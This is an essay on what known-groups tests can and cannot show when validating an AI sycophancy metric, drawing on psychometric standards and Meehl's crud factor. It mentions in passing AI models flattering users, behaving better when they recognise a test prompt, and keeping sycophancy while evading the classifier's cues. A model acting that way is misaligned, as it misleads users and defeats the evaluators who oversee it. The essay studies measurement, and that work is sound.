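# What known-groups tests can and cannot show about a new AI behaviour metric

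## What a known-groups test is

In a known-groups test, researchers check a new measure by applying it to groups that they already believe, on other grounds, to differ in some trait. They then see whether the scores differ in the expected way. *Known groups method*, a short entry on the stroke rehabilitation website Strokengine, gives the example of a depression scale, on which a group without depression should score lower than a group with depression. Psychologists have made such comparisons since at least the 1920s, and medical researchers now routinely use them to check patient questionnaires. More recently, researchers have used the test in work on AI, where the groups consist of language models or their outputs and the measure is often software.

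Suppose a research team builds a classifier, a program that reads a language model's response and returns a number for how sycophantic it is. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) describes sycophancy as the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. The team has no authoritative record of which responses are sycophantic, so it cannot mark the classifier right or wrong. But it has reason to think that models released in 2024 were more sycophantic than models released in 2026, because developers trained against the behaviour in between. The team runs the classifier on responses from both groups, and the 2024 models score clearly higher.

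This gap would be expected if the classifier measured sycophancy, but the answers from the 2024 and 2026 models also differ in length, punctuation, stock phrases, and use of headings and bullet points. A classifier that responded only to those habits could produce the same gap, so the gap alone does not show whether the classifier measures sycophancy or only distinguishes older models' writing from newer models'.

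The case is hypothetical but plausible. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports sycophancy scores for several generations of Google's Gemini models, using a Gemini model as the main scorer.

### Trait, metric, era and style

The trait is the behavioural tendency that the researchers want to measure, here sycophancy. Psychologists call it a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Sycophancy is postulated in this sense because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from responses.

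Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) report a popular definition from Sharma and colleagues, in which a sycophantic model favours answers that match the user's beliefs over true ones. They contrast this with Cheng and colleagues' "social sycophancy", the excessive preservation of a user's positive self-image, which has hedged, indirect language among its signs. Their own eight-item scale has an excitement component, with an item on whether the chatbot was enthusiastic about the conversation. Hedging or gushing is therefore part of sycophancy under some definitions but only a matter of style under others. A team needs to decide which definition it is using before it can say how its groups are supposed to differ.

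A metric is the whole procedure that turns a model's responses into a score: the prompts, the scorer, and the rule for combining results. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses. In *FIGS* (2026), for example, an LLM judge reads a full conversation and finds the strongest sentence that supports the user's favoured version of events. The conversation scores 2 if deleting that sentence would leave the recommendation unchanged, 3 if deleting it would change the takeaway, and 4 if the favoured claim is the whole point of the answer or comes back after pushback. The headline figure is the fail rate, the share of 390 scenarios that score 2 or higher. Moving that cut-off to 3 would make a different metric, even with the same judge and conversations.

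An era is the period in which a set of models came out, such as 2024 or 2026. Style covers wording, length, punctuation and formatting, except where these are the trait itself. Style drift is the change in style from one era to the next.

### How the test runs

The researchers first choose groups on grounds independent of the metric. If the team had used the classifier's own scores to sort its models into sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups, a difference in scores between the groups would not be evidence that the classifier works. Release dates avoid this circularity because they don't depend on the classifier. But a release date isn't evidence about sycophancy. The belief that the 2024 models are more sycophantic has to come from another source, such as developers' accounts of their training or users' complaints, and the test can be no more reliable than that belief.

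Next, the researchers predict the direction and size of the difference before looking at the scores. In *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010) explain an international panel's recommendations on health questionnaires. They want the hypothesis to state the direction and size, and they advise against framing it in p-values, because whether a difference is statistically significant depends on how many cases the researchers collected. This matters especially for AI, where researchers can easily collect ten thousand more responses and almost any gap will become significant. *Validating the ADFSCI hypotension symptom domain*, a clinical study, gives a good example of a prediction. Its hypothesis was that people with spinal cord injury who had a particular blood-pressure disorder would report more symptoms than those without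 it, by at least half a standard deviation.

The team should then score every group in the same way and, ideally, blind. Yu and Rau had responses written at five intended levels of validation, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", and asked four language models to rate them in random order without telling the models the intended level of each response. Blinding is harder when the groups come from different eras, because the prose may reveal the release date even if the team removes it from what an LLM judge reads.

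Last, the researchers compare the scores. Two statistics do most of this work. Cohen's d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / s

where s pools the spread of the two groups. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. It equals 0.5 when the scores carry no information about group, and 1 when every member of the higher group outscores every member of the lower.

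In a hypothetical example, four releases from each year are scored for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The 2024 releases score 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the 2026 releases score 35, 45, 55 and 65. The means are 65 and 50, and the standard deviation within each group is about 12.9, so d is 15/12.9, or about 1.16. AUC here is the share of the sixteen possible pairs of a 2024 and a 2026 release in which the 2024 release scores higher. It does in thirteen pairs, so AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

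By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, so 1.16 is large, even though three of the sixteen pairs are in the reverse order. *Comparison of the psychometric performance of experimental EuroQol Toddler and Infant Populations*, a study of questionnaires about young children's health, follows this convention. When both groups follow normal curves of equal spread, d determines AUC, which is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below d/√2. A "large" d of 0.8 then corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.71.

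The size of d also depends on whether the members of each group are releases or single responses. Averaging hundreds of responses into one score per release removes much of the spread, so the same data will usually give a larger d for releases. Neither statistic depends on why the groups differ. For the same spread, a 15-point gap gives the same d whether it comes from flattery or from bullet points.

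### Where the method comes from

An early version of the test appears in *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929), by the Chicago researchers Thurstone and Chave. They built a scale of attitude toward the church from statements of opinion. Readers sorted the statements into eleven piles, from most favourable to most hostile, and this sorting gave each statement a value. A person's score was the average value of the statements they endorsed. On the title page of the form, Thurstone and Chave also asked people whether they attended church frequently and whether they were active members of one.

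People who answered yes scored very differently from those who answered no. The odds were nearly ten to one that someone who said yes to either question would fall in the favourable half of the scale. But many people in the hostile half also said that they attended often and were active members.

Thurstone and Chave concluded only that the scale "does not give absurd results" where a reasonable prediction was possible, and that it seemed fair to use it "with some assurance" on groups for which nobody could make a prediction. They denied that the comparison validated the unit of measurement. A list of statements numbered in rank order might have separated the groups just as well. The same limit applies to the sycophancy classifier. Even if it ranks the two eras correctly and for the right reason, a fall in the average score from 60 to 30 would not show that sycophancy had halved.

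Cronbach and Meehl supplied the logic a generation later. If a theory about a trait implies that two groups differ, then comparing their scores tests the theory and the measure together. Their example was the church scale. They noted that it is meant to measure something other than "the crude sociological fact of church attendance", but that finding no difference between churchgoers and non-churchgoers would have seriously challenged it. A null result would be weaker evidence against the sycophancy classifier. It might mean that the classifier is poor or that the 2026 models were no less sycophantic, and we are less sure that those models improved than that churchgoers tend to view the church favourably.

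They also thought that a measure could match the groups too well. They expected only a "coarse correspondence", because members of the two groups ought to overlap, and said that too close a match would indicate that the test is "to some degree invalid". For example, intelligence tests start from items that older children pass more often, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils "would surely be suspect", presumably because it would measure little besides age.

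For language models, the counterpart of age is release date. Sycophancy presumably varied among the models released in 2024, and among those released in 2026, so a real measure of it should show some overlap between the years. An AUC of 0.99 should therefore worry the researchers more than an AUC of 0.8. This argument applies only when overlap is expected. If the researchers had instead instructed one set of chatbots to flatter users and another to challenge them, near-complete separation would not be suspicious.

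A rough grouping can serve as a first check on a more careful measure, and the measure may eventually become the better guide of the two. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgements. Later, once other evidence had built up, psychologists trusted a child's high score over the judgement of teachers who disagreed with it. Agreement with the original grouping is not enough to justify trusting a measure over that grouping, so the other evidence is necessary.

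John Hattie and Ray Cooksey set out a formal procedure for the known-groups method in 1984, on the principle that a valid test's scores should differ between groups that are expected in theory to differ. Researchers still use the terminology loosely. Rehani and colleagues, for example, compare chatbots instructed to be high or low in sycophancy and classify the comparison as "discriminant validity". A 2026 review of cancer questionnaires, *Psychometric properties of patient-reported outcome measures for health-related quality of life*, uses that term for evidence that scores are not strongly associated with measures of different traits. A metric can pass a known-groups test without having discriminant validity in this stricter sense.

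### A recent example

Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) ran a known-groups test in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*. They had language models write business decision problems at three intended levels of complexity, then scored each problem with a fixed formula drawn from four theories of task complexity. They grouped the problems by the level the prompt had asked for rather than the level the formula assigned, which avoids the most obvious circularity. Across 4,238 problems, the scores rose with the requested level of complexity, as predicted.

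| Intended tier | Scenarios | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1,465 | 16.48 | 4.21 |
| Moderate | 1,411 | 30.00 | 8.38 |
| Complex | 1,362 | 43.49 | 13.19 |

Eta squared, the share of the variance in scores that lies between the groups, was 0.587, far above the conventional threshold of 0.14 for a large effect. The table implies a Cohen's d of about 2.8 between the simple and complex tiers.

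Doleh and colleagues say the result establishes "internal" criterion validity, meaning that the formula recovers the level that the prompt requested. They say it does not establish "external" criterion validity, which would need a comparison with how long people take over the problems, how many errors they make, or how hard experts judge the problems to be.

The design makes even the internal result easier to obtain than it looks. The prompt specified how many data elements the generating model should include and how many analytical steps the task should show, and analytical steps are one of the things the formula counts. The pipeline also rejected any scenario that scored more than one tier away from its intended tier. This removed "simple" scenarios that scored as complex and "complex" ones that scored as simple, which reduced the overlap between those two groups. Although the groups separate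 well, the mean score for the complex tier is 43.49, which the formula would label "moderate" because its cut-off for "complex" is 50.

The complexity score also correlated 0.91 with the number of words in the scenario, and the correlation was still 0.86 after the researchers controlled for the intended tier. Some of this is reasonable, since a problem with many parts takes more words to state, and Doleh and colleagues report it as a limit on what they can claim for their instrument. But the tiers differed in length by design, so a program that only counted words would probably have passed the same known-groups test.

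## What psychometric standards require beyond a group difference

A measure therefore needs more support than a pass on a known-groups test. Psychologists and educational testers have spent decades working out what else to require. Their main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Psychological Association (APA), the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA).

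The newest edition of the *Standards* in AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files* dates from 2014. A joint committee is revising it, and in 2026 AERA and NCME held three sessions to tell their members about the work and hear their concerns. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues found in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and machine learning, though they presumably meant the use of AI to test people.

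### Five sources of evidence

In the 2014 edition, validity means how well theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. The evidence can come from five sources: the content of the test, the processes people use to respond to it, its internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of using it.

A known-groups test supplies evidence of the fourth kind, relations to other variables. Group membership is one such variable, and it is relevant when the theory behind a test implies that two groups should differ, or that they should not. But this kind of evidence includes much more than group differences. Researchers can also look for convergent evidence, which is agreement with other measures of the same trait, and for evidence of discriminant validity. They can examine both at once with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table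 of correlations among several traits measured in several ways. They can also check how well the scores predict some later outcome.

The three associations ask researchers to write down the propositions that an interpretation depends on and support each of them, but do not require all five kinds of evidence for every test. Strong support for one proposition does not reduce the need to support the others. Interpreting the sycophancy classifier's scores depends on several propositions: that its prompts give models a fair chance to be sycophantic, that it responds to flattery and agreement rather than to formatting, and that a release would score about the same on a fresh set of prompts. A gap between the 2024 and 2026 models is weak evidence for the second proposition and almost no evidence for the other two.

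### The other four sources, for a sycophancy classifier

**Content.** The team could gather evidence about content before scoring any model. Suppose it defines sycophancy as giving way to users on matters of fact and overpraising their work. Experts could sort the prompts by which behaviour each one might draw out, and judge whether the set covers both. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on psychological measurement, calls the two possible faults "gaps" and "intrusions". A depression questionnaire with no question about sleep has a gap, and one that asks about impulsivity has an intrusion. If every prompt were an arithmetic question to which the user suggests a wrong answer, the classifier would have a gap because no prompt would test for excessive praise. If the scoring instructions added points for long answers, they would contain an intrusion.

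**Response processes.** With human tests, this evidence concerns how test takers arrive at their answers and how judges arrive at their marks. A judge who marks an essay for its content should not be swayed by the handwriting, and a classifier that scores sycophancy should likewise not be swayed by headings and bullet points. The team could ask human readers to highlight the passages that make a response sycophantic, then check whether deleting them lowers the classifier's score.

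A model that endorses a user's false claim may be deferring to the user or may just be wrong. The team can check by asking the same question without the user's opinion. If the model still makes the mistake, the mistake is poor evidence of sycophancy.

**Internal structure.** If sycophancy is a single tendency, releases that give way on facts more than others should also praise poor work more than others. If the two behaviours vary independently, a single average score would be misleading, and the team would do better to report two scores. This is hard to check with few models, since a correlation of 0.5 across eight releases has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Studies of internal structure can also show whether particular items work differently in different groups. This is part of testing measurement invariance, which requires that models with the same level of the trait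 have the same expected score in both eras.

Harmful consequences of using a test count against its validity when they come from something in the score that is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a developer rejects the less sycophantic of two candidate models because the classifier gave it a higher sycophancy score for using more headings. That mistake is evidence against interpreting the score as a measure of sycophancy. If the classifier is accurate, and users leave after the developer releases the less sycophantic model because they miss the praise, the developer might reconsider its policy but would have no new reason to doubt the measurement.

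If developers train models to lower the score, the models may stop using the phrases that the classifier responds to but keep flattering users in other words. Evidence collected before that training would then no longer show what a low score means.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose account of validity shaped the modern *Standards*, described two general threats to the meaning of a score. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the trait. For example, pupils who are still learning English may lose marks on a mathematics test because they can't follow the wording. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test misses important parts of the trait, as when an anxiety test records sweating and heart rate but ignores what people think and feel.

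Style drift is the obvious source of irrelevant variance for the sycophancy classifier, but a known-groups test can also miss underrepresentation. Suppose the classifier detects only praise, and between 2024 and 2026 developers trained their models to praise less but did nothing to stop them giving way on facts. The scores would fall as predicted, because the groups differ in the part of sycophancy that the classifier measures. The team would conclude that sycophancy had declined, even though the models still gave way as often as before when users pushed back with a false claim.

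Reducing one threat can make the other worse. The team could remove most stylistic influence by asking only yes-or-no factual questions, but the metric would then miss excessive praise. Open-ended requests for feedback on a poem or a business plan would capture praise, but also the differences in length and tone that the team wanted to exclude. A reasonable design uses both kinds of prompt and reports their results separately.

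### Validating an interpretation and a use

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that researchers validate a proposed interpretation and use of scores, rather than the test itself. The 2014 *Standards* take the same position and rule out the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Scores that are good evidence for one purpose may be poor evidence for another.

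Kane's method is to lay out the chain of inferences from a performance to a decision, then look for the weakest link. For the classifier, the chain might run as follows:

1. Scoring: the number given to each response reflects how sycophantic that response is.
2. Generalisation: the average over these 500 prompts is close to the average over other prompts of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: a model that is sycophantic on test prompts is also sycophantic with real users.
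4. Decision: a model that scores below 40 is fit to release.

The gap between the 2024 and 2026 models gives some support to the first inference, if the team can rule out style as the explanation. It gives little support to the third, because both groups answered the same artificial prompts. A model might recognise a test prompt and behave better than it would with a user, and the 2026 models might be better at recognising one. The gap doesn't support a cut-off of 40, because the 2024 models could score higher than the 2026 models whether the acceptable level of sycophancy were 40, 10 or 70.

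The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on what the team wants to claim. The claim that these eras differ on the team's prompts needs very little, but the claim that the newer models are less sycophantic needs evidence about style and coverage. A company that wants to block individual responses with the classifier needs evidence about individual responses, which an AUC of 0.81 between releases, as in the earlier example, does not provide.

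### COSMIN's rules for known groups

The *Standards* set no pass mark for a group difference, but COSMIN, the health-measurement initiative behind the recommendations of Mokkink and colleagues, does. Its current criteria appear in Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee's *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (2024). The evidence on a questionnaire is sufficient if at least 75% of the results agree with hypotheses set in advance, and insufficient if at least 75% go against them. If half the predictions hold, the evidence meets neither criterion.

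The predictions may concern group differences or correlations with other measures. COSMIN now expects the people reviewing a questionnaire to set them, rather than rely on the original researchers' predictions. *Measuring carer quality of life in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, a review of questionnaires for carers, follows this procedure. The reviewers specified the effect sizes they expected, using correlations for comparisons with other instruments and d for comparisons between groups, and calculated the observed effect sizes where the studies had not reported them.

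For researchers planning a study, COSMIN still gives its top rating only if they state the expected direction and size of each difference beforehand. It also calls for at least 100 patients in each group and rates fewer than 30 as inadequate. Four releases per era would fall far short. The sycophancy team could reach 100 within minutes by counting responses instead of releases, but any number of responses from one release would provide evidence about only that release.

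COSMIN's current checklist for judging the quality of a study has a box for known-groups comparisons. *Structural Validity, Reliability, Measurement Invariance, and Construct Validity* (Verdoodt, Reijnders and colleagues, 2025), which reviews a questionnaire on personal growth, reproduces the checklist. The box covers whether the researchers adequately described the important characteristics of the subgroups. For language models, these would include typical response length, formatting and capability. Describing them would at least show readers how else the eras differ, but the box does not specifically require researchers to control for those differences.

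The 75% rule has a similar weakness, because it counts each prediction separately even when all of them could succeed or fail together. Suppose the team predicts that, for each of ten developers, the 2024 model will score higher than the 2026 model, and all ten predictions hold, well above the 75% threshold. But if the whole industry changed its formatting habits over those two years, that one change, unrelated to sycophancy, could have confirmed all ten.

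COSMIN's criteria also include an AUC of at least 0.70 for comparisons with a gold standard, meaning an accepted measure of the same thing. A release date is not a gold standard for sycophancy, so this threshold does not apply when the classifier is tested against release dates.

Under COSMIN, a questionnaire cannot qualify on group differences alone. The guideline covers nine measurement properties and recommends that reviewers assess content validity first and hypothesis testing eighth. If high-quality evidence shows that a questionnaire's content is inadequate, reviewers can stop there and advise against using it, however well it separates the groups.

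### How far AI evaluation meets these standards

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the validity of language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 for the final review. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it.

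| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Used a realistic task or compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Some of these figures make the field look better than it is. The 53.4% includes articles that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Most of the benchmarks in the row on realism were counted because reviewers judged the tasks themselves to be realistic. Only 23 compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. About half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness.

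The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, their average agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, and only 8.1% of its articles concerned alignment, the area closest to sycophancy. Its questions did not cover known-groups tests, so it can't show how often researchers rely on them. It does show that the evidence that should accompany such a test is often missing, since only about a third of the articles compared their benchmark with similar ones, as convergent evidence requires.

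Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations and a checklist. Several checklist items would help the sycophancy team directly, such as measuring the effect of format constraints, validating any software that interprets the responses, and investigating whether failures correlate with something other than the target. They try the checklist on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They want more clarity when people treat the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning. This illustrates Kane's distinction, since the two interpretations of the same benchmark differ in strength.

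Two other works from 2025 offer frameworks instead of counts. Hanna Wallach and colleagues, in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels: the broad concept with all its competing meanings, the explicit definition a team adopts, the instrument it builds, and the measurements it obtains. Separating these levels helps to locate a disagreement. Suppose people believe the 2024 models were more sycophantic because users complained about gushing, but the team has defined sycophancy as giving way on facts. The prediction and the classifier then concern different things, so neither a gap nor the absence of one would have a clear meaning. A better classifier would not solve this, because the problem arose when the team chose its definition.

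In *Measurement to Meaning*, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim someone wants to make and work back to the evidence it needs. A score on a mathematics benchmark might support a claim about mathematics tests or about reasoning in general, and the general claim needs more evidence. Their approach is close to Kane's, adapted to a field where one group often builds a benchmark and another uses the scores to make decisions.

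### Whether standards for people apply to models

All of these requirements come from research on people and societies, and there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to software. A psychologist can usually assume that a person who understands a question will understand a paraphrase of it, but Bean and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small wording changes that would rarely matter in a human exam. A model may also have seen the test questions in training.

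It is unclear what counts as the test taker, because the same model can behave differently under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives it. Models are also less independent than patients in a trial, because developers train them on overlapping data and sometimes on other models' outputs. Both problems make it hard to apply statistical methods that assume a large sample of separate individuals.

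These differences are real, but they don't excuse a metric from validation. Most of them are reasons to ask for more evidence, since we have less reason to trust a score at face value when the test taker is unfamiliar. Bean and colleagues recommend testing several phrasings of each question because models are sensitive to wording, and checking for contamination and holding some questions back because models may have memorised the answers.

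The basic logic also applies when the test taker is not human. Wallach and colleagues adapted their four levels from political science, where researchers use similar distinctions to measure how democratic a country is. Countries have no minds, and there are fewer than two hundred of them, but researchers can still ask whether an index of democracy leaves out press freedom or gives countries higher scores for being wealthy. They can ask the same kinds of questions about a sycophancy score.

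COSMIN's thresholds of 100 patients per group and 75% of hypotheses confirmed are conventions for health questionnaires, and nobody has shown that they are right for language models. Although samples of models are small, researchers can put the same question to a model a thousand times, change one sentence of the prompt, or retrain the model and test it again, none of which they could do with a patient. For AI metrics, such experiments can supply much of the evidence that psychologists have had to seek in correlations across large groups of people.

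## Why a difference between groups does not identify the trait

A simple equation shows what a group difference leaves open. Write a model's score as

S = aT + bZ + e

where T is the amount of the trait, here sycophancy, Z is the amount of some stylistic habit, such as writing long answers, and e is noise that averages out to zero. The weights a and b belong to the metric. They give the change in the score when the trait or the habit increases by one unit. A pure measure of sycophancy would have b = 0, and a pure style detector would have a = 0.

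The noise averages out in both eras, so the gap between the two average scores is

gap = a × (difference in T) + b × (difference in Z)

The team observes only the gap, which was 15 points in the earlier example. Sycophancy might account for all 15 points, or style might. Sycophancy might also account for 20, with a change in style cancelling 5 of them. Collecting more responses would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not separate the effect of sycophancy from that of style. The team can ignore the effect of style only if it knows that the metric doesn't respond to style or that style stayed the same. But answers from different eras differ measurably in length and formatting.

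A real score may respond to dozens of habits, and flattery may raise it more in a short answer than in a long one. Each complication adds another unknown to the right-hand side of the equation, but the team still has only one difference between groups from which to estimate them all.

### Three instruments

Suppose T, Z and e vary independently within each era, each with a variance of 1, and both T and Z average 2 units higher in the older era. Three instruments then give the following results.

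| Instrument | Score | Cohen's d | AUC | Correlation with trait within an era | Correlation with trait, eras pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T + e | 1.41 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| B | Z + e | 1.41 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.41 |
| C | (T + Z)/√2 + e | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

For A, the variance of the scores within an era is 1 + 1 = 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41 and a gap of 2 gives a d of 1.41. The earlier formula converts that to an AUC of 0.84. The arithmetic for B is identical, with Z in place of T. If the variables follow normal curves, the scores from A and B have exactly the same distribution in each era, so a known-groups test could not distinguish A from B, however much data it used. But B is useless for deciding which of two models from the same era is more sycophantic.

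Instrument C separates the eras better than A because it adds the style gap to the trait gap. Its scores also have a variance of 2, and the gap between the eras is 4/√2, or 2.83, so d is 2.0. A team that tried several classifiers and kept the one with the highest AUC would therefore choose C, even though A is the better measure of the trait.

The last column shows how a second check can mislead the team. If the team compares B's scores with accurate human ratings of sycophancy for equal numbers of old and new models, it will find a correlation of about 0.41, entirely because T and Z both fell between the eras. To discover that B does not respond to the trait, the team has to compare models within a single era. B also violates measurement invariance, because two equally sycophantic models from different eras have expected scores 2 points apart.

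These results depend on style having changed as much as the trait did. If Z had shifted by only 0.5, B would have a d of 0.35 and an AUC of 0.60, and A would separate the eras better than C. A known-groups test is more informative when style barely changed, but the team would need to show that it did.

### How far a pass should move belief

Suppose the team begins by thinking it equally likely that its classifier tracks sycophancy or only style. If it tracks sycophancy, the chance of passing is 0.9, with some allowance for bad luck and for the possibility that the 2026 models didn't improve. If it tracks only style, the chance is 0.8, because style also changed and probably in a direction that lowers the score. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the classifier tracks sycophancy after a pass:

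(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.53

The chances of a failure are 0.1 and 0.2, so a failure lowers the probability to 0.33. This is a drop of 17 percentage points, compared with a rise of three after a pass.

How strongly a pass counts as evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances, here 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. At that ratio, the team would need nineteen independent passes to raise its confidence from 50% to 90%. Repeating the test on the same two eras would not provide independent passes, because the same style drift would help the classifier each time. If the team compared answers matched for style, a style detector might have only a one-in-ten chance of passing, and a single pass would then be enough.

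The 0.8 is a guess, and the answer depends fairly strongly on it. If the change in style were as likely to raise the score as to lower it, a style detector would pass about half the time, and a pass would raise the probability to 64%.

The 0.9 also depends on how sure the team is that the older models were more sycophantic. Suppose it is only 60% sure, and a good sycophancy metric would pass 95% of the time if the belief is right and 5% if it is wrong. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, which is lower than the style detector's 0.8. A pass would now reduce the probability that the classifier tracks sycophancy to 42%, and a failure would raise it to 67%. This happens because the team is surer that style changed than that sycophancy did.

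### When a failure is ambiguous

Meehl (1990) explains in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that a prediction never follows from a theory alone. It also depends on auxiliary theories, such as a theory about what the test measures, and on the assumptions that nothing else is pushing the result the other way and that the researchers carried out the study as described. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of these other premises is false.

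For the sycophancy classifier, a missing gap might mean that:

- the classifier does not respond to sycophancy
- the 2026 models are as sycophantic as the 2024 models
- the prompts gave neither group a reason to flatter anyone
- the team ran the older models with settings that ordinary users never had
- there were too few models to detect a real difference
- a change in style cancelled the change in the trait

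Instrument C illustrates the last possibility. If the newer models were 2 units higher on Z instead of 2 units lower, the two shifts would cancel and C would show no gap. Its correlation with the trait within an era would still be 0.5.

The easiest of these problems to foresee is a sample that is too small. Meehl compares a study with a 60% chance of detecting a true effect to a chemist who tests for acids with a jar of test papers, 40% of which are the wrong kind. Nobody would count that chemist's negative results against a theory.

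Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, discusses the same difficulty for language models, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. When scores conflict with a theory about a capability, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first, because machine learning is still developing rigorous ways to validate its tests. That seems right for a new classifier if there is good evidence for the belief about the groups. But if the only evidence is a developer's announcement that its latest model flatters less, the belief is as suspect as the classifier.

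The team can narrow the possibilities by asking people to read a sample of the same responses. If the readers find more flattery in the 2024 answers but the classifier shows no gap, the prompts and the belief about the groups are probably sound, and the classifier is probably at fault.

### The crud factor

Meehl gives a general reason to expect irrelevant measures to pass, though a 0.8 chance may seem high for a metric that has nothing to do with sycophancy. In the social sciences, he writes, "everything correlates to some extent with everything else." He calls this the crud factor.

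His main illustration is a questionnaire that the University of Minnesota gave to 57,000 high-school seniors in 1966. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 variables, including father's education, birth order, religion and whether the pupil liked school. All 105 pairs had a statistically significant relationship. They then split leisure activities and school clubs into separate items, which made 45 variables and 990 pairs. Of those pairs, 92% had a significant relationship. For example, 83% of Baptist pupils said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans.

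Another of Meehl's examples is very close to a known-groups test. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire, had a pool of 550 items, and 507 of them separated men from women in data on about 25,000 Mayo Clinic patients of each sex. Those 507 included items about liking poetry, teasing animals, having warm hands and feet, and thinking Lincoln greater than Washington. A researcher could have proposed almost any of the 550 items as a measure of femininity and, if they guessed the direction correctly, reported a significant difference between the known groups.

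Meehl stresses that these differences are real, not sampling error. They have many interacting causes, and someone who knew enough could explain every one of the differences. But researchers can count any of them as support for a weak theory that predicts only that one group will score higher.

Meehl estimates how often a false theory would seem to be confirmed by a significant difference between groups. Suppose a researcher picks a false theory and, independently, two variables at random, then pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between them. Suppose also that the average correlation between variables in the field is 0.30. If the researcher splits people at the median of the first variable, the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations on it, and so by about 0.30 × 1.6, or 0.48, on the second. With 37 people in each half, which Meehl found typical of the journals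 he leafed through, the chance of a significant result is about 0.64. Because the researcher picked the direction at random, the chance of a significant result in the "predicted" direction is half that, about one in three. If the average correlation is 0.40, this chance rises to 0.43. Meehl considers these figures too low, because researchers with common sense guess the direction better than chance.

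True theories do not necessarily pass such tests much more often than false ones. Meehl considers a true theory whose test relies on two auxiliary theories, each with a probability of 0.85, an assumption of no interference at 0.80, and correct execution at 0.90. If all of these hold, the test has a 0.96 chance of detecting the effect. He puts the overall chance of success at 0.59, but the five numbers multiply to 0.50. Dividing this by the 0.43 for a false theory gives a ratio of about 1.16, close to the 1.125 in the sycophancy example.

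Researchers cannot solve this problem by disregarding small effects and trusting large ones, because the correlations that make up the crud factor are real and not always small. Some treat the crud factor as a threshold for this purpose. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, for instance, describes it as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are "nothing but noise", though it also points readers to a critique, *Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020). The critique finds that misunderstanding of the crud factor is common and deep-seated. Its definition, quoted in *The regression trap*, concerns "real non-zero correlations" that arise from causal structures. Meehl found typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 between the personality inventory's clinical scales, and a gap of 0.48 standard deviations is close to what researchers call a moderate effect. Meehl also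 admitted that nobody had accurate figures for the average size of the crud factor in any given field.

A fairer objection is that Meehl was writing about people, whose traits share causes in their genes and upbringing. He exempted pure experiments, in which researchers manipulate the cause themselves, but a comparison of model releases doesn't qualify because the team doesn't control how the models differ. Training data, training methods, capability and house style can all change between 2024 and 2026, and any measure that responds to one of them may distinguish the older models from the newer ones. The Minnesota figures can't show how strong this effect is among language models.

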